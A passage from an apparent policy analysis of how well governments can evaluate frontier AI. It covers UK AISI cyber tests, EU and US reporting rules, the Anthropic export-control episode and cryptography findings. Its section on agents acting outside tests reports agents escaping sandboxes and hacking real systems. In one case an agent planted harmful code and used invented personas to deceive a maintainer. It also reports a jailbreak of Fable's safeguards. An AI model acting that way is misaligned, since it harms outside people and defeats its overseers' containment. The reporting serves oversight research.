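The setup error is the most important of these conditions for judging the institute's competence, because it was the only one the testers did not choose. They gave the models more initial access than they intended. The error occurred despite five months of work and a review by the NCSC. To its credit, the institute disclosed the error with the results. The comparison between models also remains informative if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed. Correcting the error and rerunning the test would show how much it mattered.

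GPT-6 Astra's perfect score is also limited because it covers only the 11 runs that finished. Leaving out runs that stopped for technical reasons is reasonable, but if any stopped because the model was stuck, the true success rate is lower. A complete report would give the number of unfinished runs and the reason each one stopped.

UK AISI's result supported OpenAI's own rating of Astra with evidence from a different kind of test. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had already written that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability, its highest category. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

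Irregular, a private outside evaluator, had also noticed the jump. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model found flaws in widely used software, including part of a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. The public would therefore probably have learned that GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking even if UK AISI had not existed. But exploiting single programs is different from taking over a defended network. UK AISI's demonstration of a network takeover was new, and the NCSC's involvement made it more relevant to the attacks Britain faces.

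The test is still among the best evidence that UK AISI's expertise has grown. In late 2023 its predecessor had 14 researchers and no such test network. Three years later the institute could commission a realistic network, obtain an unreleased model without safeguards, run the test in four days and report the result along with its main faults. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that the team had expected the network to hold out for much longer, so the institute's ability to build tests has grown faster than its ability to predict what models will do.

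### Tests that contractors helped to make

SpecterOps' role makes it unclear whose expertise Zero Energy demonstrates. Outside security firms also helped build the advanced tasks in UK AISI's wider set of 95 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute also worked with Irregular on a study which found that evaluators need to give models large token budgets to see what the models can do.

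Hiring outside specialists is sensible because a government would waste money employing a full-time expert for every kind of network and laboratory. A contractor's test can also be good evidence of expertise within government if staff decided which ability to measure, noticed faults in the design and interpreted the results, but not if they only paid for a benchmark and recorded the score.

One way to tell is to ask staff to check a sample of the answers. Suppose a contractor supplies several hundred questions with answers, and government chemists work through 60 chosen at random. If they find no mistakes, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the answers are wrong. A body that can't do this can't tell whether a model answered a question incorrectly or the answer key was wrong.

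Contractors may also have an interest in the result. The benchmark DualChem, for example, comes from Scale AI, which sells data and services to AI developers. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. These ties don't make the benchmark wrong, but a government that relied on it to assess Meta's models should have its own staff or a laboratory without such ties check the questions and scoring. It should also make sure developers can't buy similar questions as training data, because a model might then do well without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

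Overlapping contracts also make outside confirmation less independent. Irregular's findings on GPT-6 Astra agree with UK AISI's, but the two organisations had already worked together on how to run such tests. If they shared a flawed method, their results would still agree. A check by a team with different tools would be more convincing.

### Agents that acted outside the tests

In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reports that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the tests gave them wide freedom and involved real external systems.

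In the worst incident, an agent tried to add harmful code to an open-source software project. It invented online personas to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, according to UK AISI, quoted in Alspach (2026), *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, treats the incident as part of a growing problem of control.

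UK AISI had good reason to expect this risk. In March it had published a benchmark for measuring whether agents can break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from other systems. In April an agent in one of its own sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of its research history. In July its engineers had used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its research platform. The institute therefore had the capacity to recognise the risk, but its performance was weaker because it did not apply its expertise well enough to its own tests.

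The same week, an outside American firm, Frontier Security, reported another failure. It said Kimi K3 had escaped from a cyber-testing environment that UK AISI had developed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Frontier Security presented the escape as a sign of weak controls on the model. It may equally show a weakness in the environment. But the escape alone doesn't prove that UK AISI's design was at fault, because whoever set up the sandbox could also have made a mistake.

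AI companies did no better. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026), and Anthropic reported failures of its own. Government testers were therefore not unusually careless, but a public body that advises companies on safe testing should arguably meet a higher standard than the companies do. It also needs developers' trust, because they may hesitate to hand over an unprotected model if they doubt the testers can contain it.

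UK AISI responded on 28 September by reporting a new simulation for studying the same behaviour, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. On 1 October it described changes to the security of its test environments and the work that remained. It also released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's actions and decide which ones to investigate. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during the incident. The American center has since issued guidance on preparing for incidents in training and testing.

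The new simulation is the best sign that the institute learned from the failure, because it turned the accident into a repeatable test for later models. It does not show whether the repairs worked. The setup error in Zero Energy came in November, after the October changes, although it gave models too much access inside a simulation and did not let them reach real systems.

To judge the repairs, a researcher would need to know how many unauthorized actions occurred per thousand test runs before and after October, and how long staff took to notice each one. The rate alone could be misleading because newer models may try to escape more often and a better monitor will catch attempts that were previously missed. An outside team could therefore run the same set of escape attempts against the old and new environments. UK AISI already does similar work for AI companies by trying to defeat their internal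 monitors, and it could invite one of those companies, or another government, to test UK AISI's monitors in the same way.

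## How far governments depend on what companies report

Government tests produce only a small part of what officials know about frontier AI. Much of the rest is company self-reporting, which is safety information a government has only because the developer produced and supplied it. A government can hire a hundred researchers and still get most of its facts from the companies it is judging, which counts against the view that governments became competent judges of AI after 2022. This dependence can be measured, at least roughly.

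### Sorting the claims in a document

The method is to take a government decision or report and trace each factual claim to whoever produced it:

1. Write down every factual claim that the conclusion needs, splitting sentences that contain two.
2. Find out whose staff measured, counted or observed each fact.
3. Sort the claims into three groups: produced by the company, produced by the company and checked by government, and produced by government.
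4. Mark the claims that would change the conclusion if they were false.

A check of a company's claim should count only if it could have shown that the claim was wrong. Governments can meet this standard by repeating the company's test or reading its raw records, but not by reading its report and finding it plausible.

The table applies the method to ten claims from UK AISI's December 2026 report on Zero Energy, the simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into.

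| Claim | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| Nobody planted a weak path into the network | government |
| No security team was watching the network | government |
| A setup error gave the models extra access | government |
| GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run | government |
| GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run | government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt | government |
| The successful models built or repaired their own tools | government |
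| GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 | company, with a government check |
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | company, with a government check |
| The model tested was an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra | company |

Government produced 70 percent of the claims, the company produced 20 percent with a government check, and the company alone produced 10 percent. Some of these classifications are debatable. The cost claim is in the middle group because it depends on OpenAI's prices and on how much the model was used, which the testers could count. The safeguards claim is also in that group because the testers would have noticed if the model had refused to attack. A stricter classification could exclude the claim about the network from the government's share because a contractor helped build it, which would lower that share to 60 percent.

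Only OpenAI knows how the tested version differed from the one it released a week later. UK AISI could reduce its dependence on OpenAI by repeating some runs on the public model. The institute compared its result with OpenAI's "Critical" category, so the company supplied the standard as well as the model. OpenAI could also have prevented the test by refusing access to the unreleased model.

A test report is close to the best case for government, while the European Commission's knowledge of the summer's accidents, in which AI agents escaped from company tests, is much nearer the worst. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for all instances of their models breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A report based only on their answers would have a government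 share of zero. Victims such as Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agent hacked, could confirm part of what the companies report, but they know nothing about breaches elsewhere.

The result therefore depends on which documents a study uses. A fair study would examine every major AI decision a government made in a year, or a random sample of them, rather than rely on the reports that testing institutes choose to publish. In the United States, such a study would now have little material. Congress began asking in August 2026 why the American testing center had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News.

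### What companies have to report

The EU has the most detailed reporting duties. According to the European Commission's guidance on the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission of those models, evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A company that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also gives the EU AI Office a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the market. The report contains the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, a description of its tests and safeguards, and any reports from outside evaluators.

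| Rule | What developers report | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | a safety framework, a report on each model, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | the AI Office, which can demand documents and access to the model |
| California's SB 53 | a published framework, a published report with each new model, and critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | the attorney general, who can sue, but no agency has a power to test models |
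| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | a published framework, and incidents within 72 hours | a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |

SB 53 relies mostly on what large developers publish. They must follow their published frameworks, and the law forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must also assess the risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may be the state's best chance of learning that a published claim is false.

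What California learns from incident reports depends as much on how the law defines an incident as on the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer whose agent hacked another company during a test might therefore not have to report the hack. A low number of reports could mean that models were safe, that companies missed incidents or that the definition excluded them, so it is a poor measure of what California knows.

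The voluntary American pact of September 2026 provides even less because, according to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies police themselves as President Trump asked. Until it does, a statement that companies are keeping to the pact belongs in the first group, even if a senior official makes it.

The signatories of a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders similarly argued that the most demanding duties in Europe rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories, who included three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including figures for computing use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise the AI Act's reliance on self-regulation, but their criticism is not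 fully independent of the letter, since two of the three work with The Future Society, one of the groups behind it.

### What Europe asked for in 2026

Before its powers took effect, the AI Office could only request information from companies, and it had limited success. In March an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information, including the already mandatory summary of their training data (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

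Anthropic's Mythos model then made the problem more urgent. Reports about its hacking abilities prompted the Polish member Piotr Müller's parliamentary question about the EU's technical capacity to enforce its rules. In her reply, Henna Virkkunen gave the AI Office's staff numbers and pointed to help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández. Virkkunen added that access would become mandatory in August where necessary.

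The reply does not settle Müller's question. Anthropic offered access voluntarily, and to an agency that does not enforce the AI Act. ENISA seems to have published no test results, whereas UK AISI had published results for a version of Mythos from April.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers.

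MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported that more than 30 companies received requests. These were requests for information rather than investigations, and most were probably not about safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, says that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them.

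The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen described the requests in similar terms in a speech on 14 October, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. By then the AI Office was also looking into the escaped agents. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

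The office found gaps in the documents, which is modest evidence of expertise, because an office that could not understand the documents would have had trouble finding them. It would be much better evidence if the office published what was missing, since it takes technical knowledge to notice a missing record of what the agent did, but not to notice a missing signature.

After a special meeting on 9 October, the Scientific Panel contributed questions to the requests about the incidents. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers will be hard to check because a company can list only the breaches it noticed, so the company with the worst monitoring could send the shortest list. To test whether a list is complete, officials would have to examine a sample of the company's records of what its agents did, or compare the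 list with reports from victims and employees.

Mätzler notes that the AI Office now has a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. A useful yearly figure would be the share of serious incidents that the office first learned about from someone other than the developer.

### The power to run evaluations

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a company can face a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if its lawyers supplied it (European Commission's *Article 91*). If a company doesn't reply to the first request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. But officials can punish a false answer only if they find out it is false.

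Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand anything from ordinary access through a programming interface to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. It can also set minimum speeds so that a company can't frustrate a test by supplying a very slow connection.

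One unusually careful provision lets the Commission tell a company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could learn the test questions and train later models to answer them safely, without making the models safer in other situations.

On paper, these powers go well beyond the voluntary access that UK AISI and the American center get, and they could move many claims from the first group to the second or third. But there is no public sign that the Commission had used them by early December 2026. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The steps it has announced since then are requests for information. According to the Commission, the Scientific Panel was still working out the scope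 of its first work on evaluations in late November.

Four months is a short time to prepare a demanding test, so the lack of evaluations doesn't show that the office can't run one. It has been preparing to buy help. According to the European Commission's online guidance, a call for tenders on technical assistance included a part on evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and it can choose members of the Scientific Panel for this without a further selection procedure.

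The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers argue this puts the summer's incidents outside the Commission's powers. By contrast, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes those powers as covering evaluation before release. If the lawyers are right, the EU would depend most on what companies report about the period before release, which is when the incidents happened.

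The power to evaluate models may still be useful when no evaluation takes place, because companies that expect one have a reason to report accurately. The law firm Paul Weiss warned clients that companies that have not signed the Code of Practice might face more requests for information and for access to their models. A researcher could measure this effect by comparing how many test results, failures and limitations companies disclosed in reports filed before and after August 2026.

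### People who work on both sides

Governments also depend on developers for staff. Three senior figures at the British and American institutes once worked at OpenAI, whose models those institutes test. This probably reduces dependence on company reports, because someone who has trained frontier models knows what a report might leave out. But evaluators who were trained at a few companies may share those companies' assumptions about which risks matter and which tests are good enough.

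Some people have moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who had set up the British taskforce as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic that October. Officials who hope for a job that pays several times as much may be reluctant to annoy the company that could offer it, though neither move shows that anyone did a company a favour while in government.

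A few well-known cases aren't enough to tell how often people move between AI developers and government institutes. An institute could record four facts about each technical employee: any developer they worked for, any shares they still hold in a developer, whether they have assessed that company's models, and where they went within two years of leaving. It could publish the totals without naming anyone. Shares deserve the most attention because their value, unlike that of a past salary, depends on the company's future.

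The EU already has some conflict-of-interest safeguards for outside experts. Members of the Scientific Panel have published declarations of interest (European Commission). When the Commission chooses an expert to evaluate a model, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management or staff. The developer can object to the choice, which helps protect it from evaluators with ties to a competitor but also lets it delay the work.

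Companies influence the rules too. Model providers had their own workshops with the experts who drafted the Code of Practice, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. Some of this involvement is unavoidable, because companies know things about their models that nobody else does. To judge whether companies had too much influence, a researcher could list the changes between drafts that affected what government can verify. For example, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. If most such changes reduced verification and matched what companies had asked for, that would suggest too much influence.

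### When reliance on company data works

Regulators widely considered competent also rely on company data. Drug companies design and pay for the trials of their own medicines, and aircraft makers do most of the testing of their planes. Under the sorting method above, the approval of a new drug might have a government share close to zero, so a low share does not by itself show that AI regulators lack expertise. The more useful comparison is of the middle group, the claims that a company produced and a government checked.

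The US Food and Drug Administration often discusses the design of a drug trial with the company beforehand. It receives data on individual patients, so its statisticians can redo the analysis, and its inspectors visit trial sites. Government checks can fail, as they did in aviation with the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the plane's certification on its behalf, and two Boeing pilots concealed from it how a new flight-control system worked. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, most of it as compensation to airlines.

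Relying on company data seems to work when the regulator or an independent body has set the test methods, somebody audits the results, false reports carry a serious penalty, and the regulator's staff can recognise an error.

Frontier AI is furthest from meeting the first condition. NIST's guidance on testing is still in draft, and the Code of Practice leaves companies much choice. Such leeway is riskier here than in testing whether a drug works, where a careless trial is likely to hurt the company by hiding a real benefit. A developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes the model will fail, and careless testing makes that more likely, whether through poor instructions, few attempts or a low limit on computing.

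Audits are possible in the EU but have apparently not begun. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that outside research centers assess the American classified tests, following the model of FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. The extra step would take time and money, but the centers already work under defense contracts.

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the law's $500 million threshold. The EU's fines can be much larger, but they may still deter little if false reports are rarely discovered. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, a €15 million fine has an expected cost of €750,000, which could be less than the cost of delaying a release by a day.

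This makes the fourth condition the most important. An agency could test it directly by giving its staff a realistic model report with 20 deliberate errors, such as too few attempts or a conclusion that the data don't support, and counting how many they find.

Two teams that read a report separately can estimate how many errors it contains. Suppose one team finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so it probably found about half of all the errors. That suggests a total of about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. This is probably an underestimate, because both teams will tend to miss the errors that are hard to see. If the AI Office did this with a few model reports each year, it would learn whether its staff were getting better at checking companies' claims, which their job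 titles and degrees can't show.

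## Whether expert findings reach decisions and the public

An official may find every error in a company's report, but this achieves little if the person who decides never hears about them. Having expertise and using it therefore need separate scores. Under a combined score, a skilled institute would rate lower because ministers ignored it, and a weak one would rate higher because its director knew the president. The remedies also differ, since a government that ignores its experts needs to change whom it consults, and hiring more researchers would not help.

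### A test of use

The test takes one decision at a time and asks three questions:

1. Did officials consult the expert body before they decided?
2. Did its finding bear on the choice?
3. Can outsiders see this?

The expert advice must be dated before the decision. Its finding influenced the decision if officials would have decided differently without it. A finding that officials rejected also counts if their reason for rejecting it addressed the finding itself, because they still took it into account.

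Agreement between the advice and the decision is weak evidence that the advice influenced the decision. Suppose an institute advises restricting one model in five, and ministers restrict one in five without reading the advice. They would still agree on about 68 percent of the models (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), mainly because both leave most models unrestricted. The most informative cases are those where the finding went against what officials already wanted to do.

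If the advice is secret, the right score for the first two questions is often "unknown" rather than "no", because secret advice can be very influential. But a government with many "unknown" scores has not shown that it listens to its experts.

### The decision to restrict Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for vetted organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license before letting any foreign national use either one. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

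According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The think tank CEPA notes that both the US and the UK reviewed Fable 5 before its release. CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it describes as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president.

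The administration disputes this. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said the assessment was a job for CAISI, another part of the department. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that this kind of letter did not require such a review.

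Kessler's account shows that CAISI had a formal role, but he did not say what it had found. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers already thought so on 12 June, their finding contradicted the order and officials overrode it. But they may have reached that view only during the talks that followed.

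Officials may have relied on experts outside CAISI. An unnamed White House official said that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then felt they had "proof". The NSA knows a great deal about hacking and was using Mythos, so this would count as consulting experts, but a study that looked only at CAISI would miss it.

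Comparing Fable with other models could have tested whether that proof was sufficient. Anthropic asked eight other models, including much weaker ones, to exploit the flaw, and all of them produced the same demonstration as Fable. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but in *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, dozens of security practitioners also told CyberScoop that the reported jailbreaks did not show unique hacking abilities. CAISI could probably have run the same comparison within a day or two. The government failed to use a skill it had if nobody asked CAISI to do so, and if CAISI did run the comparison, the result apparently didn't change the decision.

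Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report that officials may have prepared the order before Anthropic released Fable 5. If they did, neither Amazon's report nor a test of the released model can fully explain the order. A dated draft would show whether officials prepared it before the release.

### The decision to reopen the models

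On 26 June the government let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, and CAISI had tested the filter.

The case for CAISI's influence is stronger here, because the new filter addressed the stated problem and CAISI could check it. Fall had also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials starting the Monday after the order. But Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were pressing the Commerce Department to restore access at the same time, so the department might have reopened the models even without a test.

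| Question | Restricting, 12 June | Reopening, 26 to 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials consult experts first? | CAISI had tested the model, and the NSA reportedly checked Amazon's findings | yes, CAISI tested the new safeguards |
| Did the finding bear on the choice? | CAISI's probably had little effect, the NSA's reportedly did | possibly |
| Can outsiders see this? | no | only through Anthropic's account |

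The clearest failure is how little the government disclosed. It had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that even the company had received only verbal evidence and a letter with no specific details of the security concern. Some secrecy about a working jailbreak is sensible, but the government could have published the level of risk it found and named the agency that assessed it.

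### Who ran the American center

CAISI had trouble keeping a director and publishing its work throughout 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removes Collin Burns as director after four days | reported hostility to Anthropic, where he used to work |
| June | The administration tells the center to stop publishing model assessments | a pause while officials carry out Executive Order 14409 |
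| 20 July | The department confirms that Chris Fall is resigning after three months | the department says the post was always temporary |
| October and November | Officials from the center begin reporting to the White House | coordination problems with the Commerce Department |

Of these events, the removal of Burns is the strongest evidence of interference, because a respected researcher lost the post before he had time to perform badly in it. Accounts differ on whether he also left the center. The Associated Press wrote that the government had fired him, while Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, withdrew an earlier statement that he would leave.

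The evidence that Fall was forced out is weaker. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that the White House had reportedly ousted both men (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). But Khanna also wrote that Fall resigned, and a Commerce official told Axios that Fall was meant to fill the post only temporarily. It is therefore safer to record his exit as a departure than as an ouster. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the center still had no permanent director sixteen weeks later.

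The instruction to stop publishing bears most directly on whether expert findings are used. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes it as a pause while the administration put the June order into effect. The order's classified test of hacking ability gave officials some reason to review what the center made public. But their deadline for developing the test was 1 August, and the Associated Press reported in November that the center was still not publishing its research.

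The halt was partial, as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July showed. Khanna's narrower complaint was that the center had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study this and publish "as appropriate". To measure the halt, a researcher could list every assessment the center completed in a year and record which ones it published, how long after completion, and which findings were removed.

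Concern about the halt crossed party lines. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible, because outside researchers and companies build on its findings. Classified findings can inform the president, but these researchers and companies can't use them.

### Whether closeness to the president helps

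In October a White House official said that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Under the plan, which Reuters reported, citing The Information, three senior officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier, so the White House's influence there had at least partly the department's consent.

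The events of June support the official's argument. CAISI had little say in the order even though it was part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed it. An expert who works alongside the president's advisers has a better chance of being consulted before a decision is made. ABC News also reports that some people expect the arrangement to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

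Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. They have not pointed to an altered finding, but the halt in publication makes one hard to detect. As a simple safeguard, staff could record and date their conclusions before any political official sees them. An inspector general could later compare that record with what the president received.

Expert advice is useful only if someone receiving it can understand it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that the White House was losing such people in the summer. David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI, and Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross's head of policy were about to leave. Moving experts there from the center could fill the gap but would leave fewer people to run tests.

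Closeness would probably raise the center's consultation score and might increase its influence on decisions. It would make its findings more visible only if the center could publish again.

### Britain's links to the center of government

The British institute is also close to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the NCSC, the national cybersecurity agency. According to Transformer, the institute is more influential across government than its American counterpart. It has continued to publish test results while maintaining these links.

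Leung's job title shows that expert advice can reach Britain's prime minister. Nobody has published an example of a decision that this advice changed, so its influence is uncertain.

When the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department in July 2026, AI policy and engagement with the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The government also announced an AI Taskforce, based in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, to promote growth and the use of AI in public services. This taskforce is different from the 2023 one that became the institute.

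The move should help the institute reach the prime minister, but may make it harder to reach other departments. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop argues that splitting the department three ways will take time and blur responsibilities. Online safety, for example, went to the culture ministry, so if UK AISI finds that a chatbot produces illegal images, its finding now has to go to another department.

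In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said in Parliament that the institute's testing before release "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images". Grok is a chatbot made by the American company xAI. Dodds asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach, as Westminster Brief records. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that many of the images were already illegal, that the government would enforce the law, and that it was still discussing further policy.

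The objection shows that testing is not enough to protect the public, but it does not show that the institute lacked skill. The institute may not have tested Grok for this harm, may have tested for it and missed the problem, or may have warned xAI, which released the model anyway. Only missing the problem in testing would count against its technical ability. Ministers also had no decision to make about the release, because the institute cannot block a model. Dodds's remedy, compulsory vetting, would create such a decision and make the institute's influence on it measurable.

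Without that power, the institute's findings mostly take effect through developers. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the two institutes' work had "materially improved the security of our systems". This is a use of government expertise, but it depends on the company's willingness to act, so it belongs in a separate column from government decisions.

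### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptographers in both governments had to judge two discoveries within a week. On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on some kinds of lattice cryptography, a leading form of encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption already in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the US government.

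The agencies responded quickly. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that on 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the second discovery was "new" and "valid" but posed no immediate threat. The same day, The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, so the finding had reached the top of the British government.

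It also affected what officials did. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NCSC kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. The agencies were advising different audiences, so the difference does not mean one of them was wrong.

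Outsiders can see these conclusions but can't check them, because neither the agencies nor the companies have named the algorithms. Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse's statement doesn't make clear whether British cryptographers repeated the analysis or trusted their American colleagues.

The lattice attack is easier to assess because Anthropic published it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that using the attack on the current US standards would take far more computation than the best earlier attacks. The NCSC also thought the research did not threaten post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026). On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

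The agreement is reassuring, but the agencies may not have reached their views independently. Several of the outside cryptographers had received the results on 16 November, and they published their assessment before either agency's view appeared. Dated working papers from the agencies would show how much of the analysis was their own.

Most of the skill involved probably predates 2022. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, secretly invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. NIST began its search for post-quantum standards in 2016 and chose the first algorithms in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released. Both governments could surely have judged a new attack on encryption in 2022, whether a person or a machine had found it.

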